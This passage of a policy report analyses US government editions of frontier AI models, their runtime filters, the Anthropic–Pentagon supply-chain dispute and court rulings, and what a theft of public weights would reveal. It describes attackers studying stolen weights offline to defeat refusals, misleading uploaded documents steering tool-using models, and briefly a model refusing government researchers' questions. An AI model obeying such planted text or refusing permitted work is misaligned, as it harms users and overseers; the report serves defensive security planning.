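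An office that follows the instructions has one fewer safeguard than a civilian agency might have, although its data is subject to stricter rules. This could happen without anyone deciding that soldiers needed less filtering, because Model Armor is a separate cloud service that needs its own approval, whereas trained refusals come with the model. New filters may therefore reach the most tightly controlled networks last.

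The effect on Gemini's safety is probably modest. Model Armor is optional, and an administrator has to attach it to an application, so an IL4 office without it may have the same protection as a company that never set it up. Google may also run other filters as part of the Gemini service. The instructions cover only IL4. Gemini on GenAI.mil runs at IL5, and it is unclear whether that version uses Model Armor.

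### Safeguards beside the model

The table compares what is known about the safeguards that run beside each edition.

| Edition | Who runs the safeguards beside the model | Can they stop an answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude for Government | Presumably Anthropic, as with other commercial use of Claude | Sometimes, if they match those on the commercial model |
| Claude Gov | Unclear, but Anthropic can't see the results | No |
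| OpenAI models on classified networks | OpenAI | Unclear |
| ChatGPT Mil | Unclear; OpenAI says that the platform has safeguards | Unclear |
| Gemini for Government at IL4 | The agency sets up Model Armor if it decides to keep it; Google may run other filters | Unclear without Model Armor |
| Grok for Government | The launch descriptions cover features, not safeguards | Unclear |

These arrangements may be changing. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, August 2026) reported that the White House was developing secret safety measures with AI companies. It is unclear whether the measures affect any government edition. If they do, they could involve new filters, further training or just new rules for staff, and only further training would change the weights.

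### Who should set the safeguards

The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department started in autumn 2025, when they discussed adding Claude to the GenAI.mil platform. The department demanded a contract that let it and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to Anthropic's complaint, the department had previously accepted both bans.

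Anthropic argued that it knew best what Claude couldn't do safely. Amodei told Emil Michael, who negotiated for the department, that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave. He also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, and argued that AI makes kinds of surveillance possible that existing law doesn't address. Anthropic offered to help the department move to another supplier if they couldn't agree.

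The department argued that the military should decide how to use its tools, within the law. Hegseth told Anthropic's leaders on 24 February that their concerns were "understandable", but that other vendors had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. As a practical example, Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told the department at a meeting in December 2025 to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the bans, which a commander under attack might not have time to do.

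The Northern District court found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any role in operations beyond its usage policy. But if Michael's account of the meeting is accurate, the call would have been a real problem in an emergency.

Anthropic's argument about reliability is stronger than its argument about surveillance, because the company has tested Claude extensively and knows a lot about how it fails. The surveillance argument is partly about what the law ought to be, and a software company has no special authority on that. The department could reply that Congress should close any gap in the law. Anthropic could answer that it doesn't have to sell its product for a harmful use in the meantime.

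Hegseth also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, which he said would compel Anthropic to provide its services without the restrictions. Invoking it would have removed the contract terms but not any refusals already in Claude's weights. The department would have needed Anthropic, or someone else with the weights and the right skills, to train those out.

On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The court found this hard to reconcile with his claim that Anthropic was a hostile company and an unacceptable risk.

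Michael was still making the case in November. In a CNBC interview quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions go beyond the two bans Anthropic had refused to drop. He may have been thinking of an earlier version of the policy, but by the end of the negotiations Anthropic had agreed to give up most of the other restrictions. Asked whether the Pentagon still used Claude, he said "Not for sort of war activities" and not for things Anthropic refuses to do. That is less definite than the department's October statement that it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

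### The two rulings

Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. She cancelled the designation, made her temporary order against the government permanent and refused to delay the ruling's effect, according to National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026).

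Lin accepted that the department is free to choose its AI supplier, and she did not give Anthropic a right to set safeguards for the military. In her view, the department had broken the law by going much further, with a government-wide ban and an order that defense contractors stop all business with Anthropic.

The department had made a second designation under another law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the designation by two votes to one.

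The law in Lin's case defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system, while FASCSA covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that the appeals court held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude's design by training restrictions into it, and that its motive didn't matter.

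The majority judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought they had read the law too broadly. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her as writing that a contractor must now agree to "the Secretary's demands" or risk being designated a national security threat. She argued that Congress had wanted to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to penalize an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

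The case isn't over. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it, arguing that the decision would expose American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

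Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and a rehearing could still end in another loss for Anthropic. It is unclear whether the government has appealed Lin's judgment. Speaking on CNBC, also on 20 November, Michael gave no hint of a settlement.

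### Whether the restrictions are in the contract or the model

The courts seem to disagree about where Claude's restrictions are. The Northern District court called the defense usage policy "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic can't enforce technologically. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the appeals court majority, said that Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude", according to the Associated Press. He also described the company as "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training".

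Once the department has its copy of the model, Anthropic can't make the department obey the contract. But before delivery, Anthropic can train the model to refuse certain requests, and those refusals will keep working without further help from the company.

There is little evidence that Anthropic had done this with the two disputed bans. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the appeals court relied on two incidents, one of which was Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at a government agency. This was probably the CDC episode, which involved the commercial model, and the refusal may have come from a filter rather than the model's training.

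The other incident was a contractual disagreement about whether a possible military operation would break the terms of use. The two courts described it differently. Steptoe reported that the government had evidence that Anthropic had asserted the operation would violate its terms. In the Northern District court's account, an unnamed Anthropic executive had made a comment to a software vendor, and Amodei had later confirmed to the department that the company had no objection. Neither incident involves Claude Gov refusing a request from a soldier.

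The appeals court asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, so it didn't need such an example. Its ruling is therefore weak evidence about what is in Claude Gov's weights.

Katsas found it reasonable for the department to worry that a "critical defense system" supported by Claude might "fail to engage". The same worry applies to any model with refusal training, including the models that OpenAI supplies with their guardrails on. It applies less to how the department used Claude, since Lauren Kahn says Claude wasn't connected to anything that could launch a weapon.

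A refusal in the weights is also easier to prepare for than one that comes from a filter, because it is there at delivery and the department's testers have a chance to find it before anyone depends on the system. A developer that runs its own filter could change it overnight. If OpenAI's classifiers can block answers, OpenAI may have a more direct way to interfere with an operation than Anthropic ever had with Claude Gov.

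The department accepted OpenAI's arrangement anyway, which suggests that its quarrel with Anthropic was mostly about contract terms and trust, and less about technical control. Lin similarly noted that "trust" was the only remaining reason specific to Anthropic.

If the appeals court's ruling stands, it could make government editions differ more from the public models. A company that wants defense contracts would have a reason to supply a checkpoint with less refusal training, so that no refusal could count as manipulation. Someone who stole the public weights would then have a model that refuses some requests the military's copy would carry out. But fine-tuning costs money, and a company might instead keep one model and rely on the department's tests to show that it does the required work.

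### What the division means for a theft

An edition with fewer filters depends more on its weights. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a model wrongly answers 2% of some kind of harmful request, and a filter misses 10% of those answers. If the two failures are independent, the share that gets through is

0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002, or 0.2%.

Suppose a model answers 2% of the requests it should refuse, and a separate filter stops nine in ten of those answers, so 0.2% get through. If someone studies the stolen weights until they can phrase the request so that the model answers half the time, the filter still stops nine in ten answers, and 5% get through. The theft makes the failure rate 25 times higher with or without the filter, but the unfiltered rate is now 50%.

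The filter might do worse than this in practice. A request that gets past the model's safeguards may also get past the filter, especially if the developer built both similarly. But the thief can't study the filter offline and would have to test it by sending requests to the live service, where someone may notice them. On a classified network, the thief would need an account or an accomplice even to try.

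Claude Gov has no filter to back up its refusals, so a weakness in its training could matter a great deal. But Anthropic says it changed those refusals, so what a thief learned from studying commercial Claude might not apply. A government edition that runs the public checkpoint with its filters switched off would be more vulnerable, because the thief would have a copy of every safeguard that stops it from answering.

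A lack of blocking filters matters less when an edition has few users and the department knows who they are. Anonymous strangers can use commercial Claude, whereas anyone who misuses Claude Gov has been through a security check and could lose a clearance or go to prison. These deterrents don't depend on the weights, so stealing the weights doesn't weaken them. But they don't protect against misleading text in a document that an honest user uploads.

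Keeping a filter private stops helping once someone steals it or its details become public. Some safeguards are models with their own weights, and a developer may store them near the main model. A thief who takes only the public version's weights doesn't get them, but an intruder who could copy one file might be able to copy several. Anyone can also now read in court records that Claude Gov's monitor can't block an answer, which would be one of the more useful things for a thief to know.

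## What a theft of the public weights would reveal

A thief who steals AI weights could learn how a government's model behaves, read the government's data, or alter the system the government is running. Public weights directly reveal how the government's model behaves if it is the same model or a close relative, but they don't let the thief read the government's data or alter its system.

An agency's data is stored separately from the model. In Gemini for Government, for example, an agency can link its documents to the model through two kinds of connector, neither of which puts them into the model's weights. Google Cloud says that a federated connector fetches matching results when an employee asks a question and keeps no copy in its index. An ingestion connector copies the documents into Google's cloud, where they stay until someone removes or updates them.

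To alter the system, the thief would need access to the computers that run it, not just a copy of the model.

The first harm can still lead to the other two if the thief uses what they know to write a document that misleads the model. If the model has access to email or files, it might then leak data or damage a record, so the risk depends on which tools it has. IL5 authorization is still pending for Google's federated connectors, which reach sources such as Gmail, Microsoft Office and Salesforce, so Gemini's military users should have fewer such tools than civilian agencies.

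The thief would also have a working frontier model. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting deployed models, points out that a competitor with stolen weights could fine-tune the model or offer it to customers at negligible marginal cost, but would still need a lot of expensive hardware. This may be the worst result of a theft, but it would be just as bad if no government used the model.

### What is in the stolen file

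The table shows how much the public weights reveal about a government edition.

| What the thief might want to know | Do the public weights show it? |
|---|---|
| What the model can do | Mostly, though fine-tuning may have added skills |
| What the model knows | Mostly, except for what it learned in later training or reads in connected documents |
| Which errors it typically makes | Yes for the same checkpoint; less reliably for a fine-tuned one |
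| What its training makes it refuse | Yes for the same checkpoint; possibly not for a fine-tuned one |
| The system prompt | No |
| The connected documents and tools | No |
| The runtime safeguards | No |
| The fine-tuning change, if there is one | No |

A model's typical errors come from training, so they are in the weights. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that models can reflect "skewed or mistaken judgments embedded in their training data". If a public model tends to rely on confident but unreliable sources, the same checkpoint in a government office probably does too. But the system prompt and the agency's documents are also part of the model's input, so two copies with identical weights can answer the same question differently.

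Anyone with an ordinary ChatGPT account can learn many of these things, including what the model knows, where it goes wrong and what it refuses. The main advantage of stolen weights is that the developer can't see the thief's tests, close the thief's account or withdraw the model. The thief can also see how the model answers without the public service's filters, which is useful for predicting how an unfiltered edition would behave.

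A fine-tuned model can keep some of its parent's weaknesses. But Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues found in 2025 that CodeLlama's predictions had moved far from its parent's, so some weaknesses may not survive fine-tuning.

### Likely carry-over for each edition

Carry-over is how much of what a thief learns from stolen public weights also holds for a government edition. The ratings in the table are this report's own judgments, because no developer or agency has published any. They apply to the case where the thief has the public model closest to the one the agency uses.

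| Edition | Likely carry-over | Fact behind the rating | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini for Government | High | Google's guide lists generally available Gemini models under their ordinary product identifiers | Fairly high |
| ChatGPT Gov | High | It launched with GPT-4o and uses models from Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service | Medium, because OpenAI doesn't name the current model |
| ChatGPT Mil | Unknown, probably high | OpenAI calls it "a custom version of ChatGPT" and has described no special training | Low |
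| Grok for Government | Unknown, probably high | The launch descriptions name no Grok version and mention no special training | Low |
| Claude Gov | Partial | Anthropic told a court that it had fine-tuned a version of Claude for classified networks | Fairly high that it is partial; low on how much carries over |
| Undisclosed classified models | Unknown | Developers have mostly not said which weights they supply | Very low for the group as a whole |

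Claude for Government would also rate as high, and so probably would GPT-5.2 in Microsoft's Secret cloud, though the evidence for GPT-5.2 is thin.

A high rating applies to a particular model, and an agency may use several. Suppose an office with Gemini for Government sends 60% of its requests to Gemini 3.8 Flash, 25% to Gemini 4 Argon and 15% to Claude Opus 5.5. A thief who stole the weights of Gemini 3.8 Flash would have the model that handles most of the office's requests, but would learn much less about how the rest are handled, especially those sent to Claude.

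"Unknown" doesn't mean low. Suppose there is a 70% chance that ChatGPT Mil runs the stolen checkpoint, so that everything carries over. Suppose also that there is a 25% chance of a fine-tuned version, for which 60% carries over, and a 5% chance of an unrelated model, for which 10% does. The expected carry-over is then

0.70 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.855, or about 86%.

These numbers are invented, and the average doesn't describe any of the three cases. A cautious planner would assume that everything a thief learned from the public weights also applies to the government edition. The Defense Department shouldn't need to guess, because it can ask OpenAI.

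A large overlap between the public and government editions may not be a serious problem in itself. Google Cloud lets agencies choose from more than 200 models, some of them open-source, and run them on infrastructure with FedRAMP High, IL4 and IL5 authorizations. The agency is responsible for making its installation comply. Anyone can download the weights of an open model, so government work on this infrastructure evidently doesn't require secret weights.

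But an agency that chooses an open model knows that its adversaries can study it, so the agency can add filters or restrict how the model is used. If a closed model's weights have been stolen, an agency using that model may still be relying on their secrecy.

### Exposure after the public model retires

A government edition can remain exposed after the public model has gone. Suppose a thief copies a checkpoint on day 0 and nobody notices. The developer retires the model from its public service on day 120, but a government edition runs it until day 450. The exposure outlasts the public product by

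450 − 120 = 330 days,

which is 73% of the time that the government edition spends running a stolen model.

These dates are also invented. Government services retire some models before the public services do and others after, and when a government service drops a model first, its exposure ends first. The example assumes, realistically, that the model stays the same. CloakLM describes models in service as long-lived checkpoints that don't change over millions of requests, so what a thief learns about such a model in the first month is still true in the fifteenth.

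The 330 days after the developer withdraws the model from the public could be worse than the 120 before them. While the model is public, outside researchers and ordinary users can find and report its weaknesses. After the withdrawal they can't, and the developer's engineers will probably give more attention to the replacement. The thief still has a copy and could become one of the few people outside the developer and the government who can examine the model.

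Discovering the theft might not help much if replacement is slow. The Defense Department took about 220 days to stop using Claude after the order of 27 February 2026. If the developer discovered the theft on day 200 and the agency took another 220 days to replace the stolen model, the agency would use it until day 420, only 30 days less than in the original plan. Changing to a newer model from the same developer should be faster.

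The newer model may not end the exposure completely. If the developer made it by training the stolen model further, some of what the thief knows may still apply to it.

### Theft of a government edition

Someone could also steal a government edition's weights. If the edition runs a public checkpoint, the thief would have the public model and would learn nothing about the government except which model it chose.

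Stealing a fine-tuned edition such as Claude Gov would reveal more. Most of its general abilities presumably come from its parent, so the thief would learn a lot about commercial Claude. But Claude Gov's refusals would be a poor guide to the commercial model's, because Anthropic changed them.

A thief with both sets of weights could subtract the parent model's weights from the fine-tuned version's to find exactly what the extra training changed. The result would be a huge table of numbers that doesn't list the government's priorities, so comparing how the two models behave would probably be more informative. If Claude Gov were much better than its parent at one dialect, the thief could guess that American agencies read a lot of material in it. Differences in what the models refuse would suggest which tasks the agencies wanted done.

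A government edition might also have memorised fragments of its training examples. It is unclear whether Anthropic trained Claude Gov on any government documents. If Anthropic used only public or invented examples, the model would contain no secrets of this kind.

Either theft could reveal some of the developer's methods, because weights can reveal some of the algorithmic innovations behind them (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, 2026). From 2012 to 2023, such innovations halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A rival that gained a year of that progress could train an equally good language model with roughly a third of the computing power it needed before. But weights would reveal only part of this knowledge, much of which is in code, documents and researchers' heads.

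A government edition might also be more dangerous if stolen because it refuses less. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter essay, argues for stronger security around models that pose more risk than a company's leading public model. It mainly covers models that companies use internally, but its examples include GPT-5.4 Cyber and GPT-5.5 Cyber, permissive versions that OpenAI offers to vetted security specialists. The same reasoning applies to Claude Gov, whose policy permits offensive cyber operations.

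Stealing a government edition instead of the public weights probably adds only modest danger if the thief is skilled, because a skilled thief could train many of the refusals out of the public version. The difference matters more if the thief has the hardware to run a model but not the expertise to retrain it.

The air gap around a classified network doesn't prevent all such thefts. Anthropic trained Claude Gov, so it presumably keeps a copy on its own systems or its cloud provider's. A thief could target that copy without having to breach the government's network.

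### The record of weight theft

As of December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed theft of a leading developer's frontier weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented case up to December 2025. Alper, in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters report from around the end of September 2026, wrote that there are few known cases of stolen weights, rather than none, but those few could include leaks such as that of Mistral's Miqu-70B.

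Reuters reported that Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, had written to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt to gain illegal access to their weights, and for details of their defences. He warned that a Chinese theft of an advanced model's weights could wipe out America's lead in AI. The companies didn't immediately respond to Reuters. Khanna had to ask the companies for this data, which suggests there is no complete record he could consult.

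The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that no theft has happened. A developer might not notice a theft, or might tell only the government. A thief who wanted to study a government agency's model would have reason to keep quiet, because the agency might replace the model if it learned of the theft.

Some widely reported incidents involved other kinds of access. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about its technology. In April 2026, unauthorized users reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview through access given to a contractor. They could use the model, but that doesn't mean they had its weights. The source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, also became public by mistake.

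A model distilled from another model, that is, trained on its outputs, would be a less reliable guide to a government edition than a stolen checkpoint. Kelley (2026) reported in *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* that the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had warned of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" distillation of American models. OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of distilling their models.

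Assessments of the chance of theft often cite *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the research organisation RAND. It argued that if AI advanced rapidly over the next few years, adequate protection would require investments "starting today". It also defined five levels of security. A company at level 3 can probably stop criminal gangs and malicious insiders. Level 4 would stop most standard operations by leading state hackers, and level 5 could plausibly stop most of their top-priority operations.

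*Closing the AI Security Gap* places the frontier companies at roughly level 3. If this is right, they are poorly protected against a determined state. The rating is the essay's own estimate. The essay also rates some of Anthropic's measures closer to level 4, including a limit on how fast data can leave its network. Because weights are so large, such a limit gives the developer time to notice a theft. If a model has a trillion weights of two bytes each, a copy would take about 18 and a half days to leave the network at 10 million bits per second. A speed limit protects a small, separate fine-tuning file less, because the file would leave much sooner.

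The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that developers' security may not stop sophisticated attackers. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields, who ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems as the top priority. Gekker and two co-authors work for Irregular, which sells security services to AI developers and could profit from the paper's recommendations. The paper discloses this, and independent reviewers checked for bias.

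Together, these assessments are a good reason to plan for a theft, but they don't provide enough evidence to estimate how likely one is in a given year.

### Defensive choices and their costs

Preventing a theft would protect both the public and government editions. Participants in Gekker and colleagues' study also gave high priority to confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect weights while a model is running, and to tamper-resistant modules for storing the weights. CloakLM proposes software that disguises how a model is arranged in a chip's memory.

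Stronger security can be expensive and unpleasant to work under. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe what the two highest security levels could require to protect a developer's methods, including shielded facilities, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel. They expect protecting weights to interfere less with productivity, because a company can keep weights on a few secured servers.

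If the weights are stolen, replacing the government's copy sooner shortens how long the thief's knowledge is useful. In the example above, retiring that copy on day 180 instead of day 450 would reduce the extra exposure from 330 days to 60. Some agencies can act much faster. Google Cloud administrators can use a policy setting to permit only approved models, so they could block a stolen model and keep others available. The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended Claude for Government four days after the February 2026 order.

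But an agency can block a model more easily than it can replace the work the model does. The National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause agency-funded work that used Anthropic's AI. Each new model can also bring new faults, and testers have less time to find them if the model is rushed into service. An agency would benefit most from having an approved alternative ready before a theft, preferably one from a different model family, though it would have to pay to test and maintain a model it might never need.

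A developer could instead fine-tune the government edition separately, so that less of what a thief learned from the public weights would apply to it. This needn't take long. OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 Cyber three weeks after GPT-5.4 Cyber, although neither had to be approved for a classified network. But the developer can't easily know which of the parent model's flaws the extra training has removed. Fine-tuning makes sense if a customer needs different behavior, as Claude Gov's customers did, but it is a poor use of effort if the only aim is to make the weights different.

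Private runtime safeguards are more promising for an edition that runs public weights, if they differ from the public service's filters. But private safeguards need computing power, staff and their own security approval, and they make mistakes. A filter that wrongly blocked 0.5% of a million legitimate requests a day would stop 5,000 of them, and users might then go back to an unapproved tool.

Independent testing of the government edition would show whether any of these measures is necessary. Testers could run the same tests on both the government and public editions and compare the results. Suppose they found 200 weaknesses in the public model and 130 of them also appeared in the government edition. The measured carry-over would be 65%, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points if the 200 were a random sample of the public model's weaknesses.

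The weaknesses that testers found wouldn't be a random sample, because they would depend on what the testers looked for, and a thief might look for something else. The testers would also need security clearances and access to both models. Their list of shared weaknesses would be so useful to anyone who had stolen the public weights that the agency would have to protect it at least as carefully as the model.
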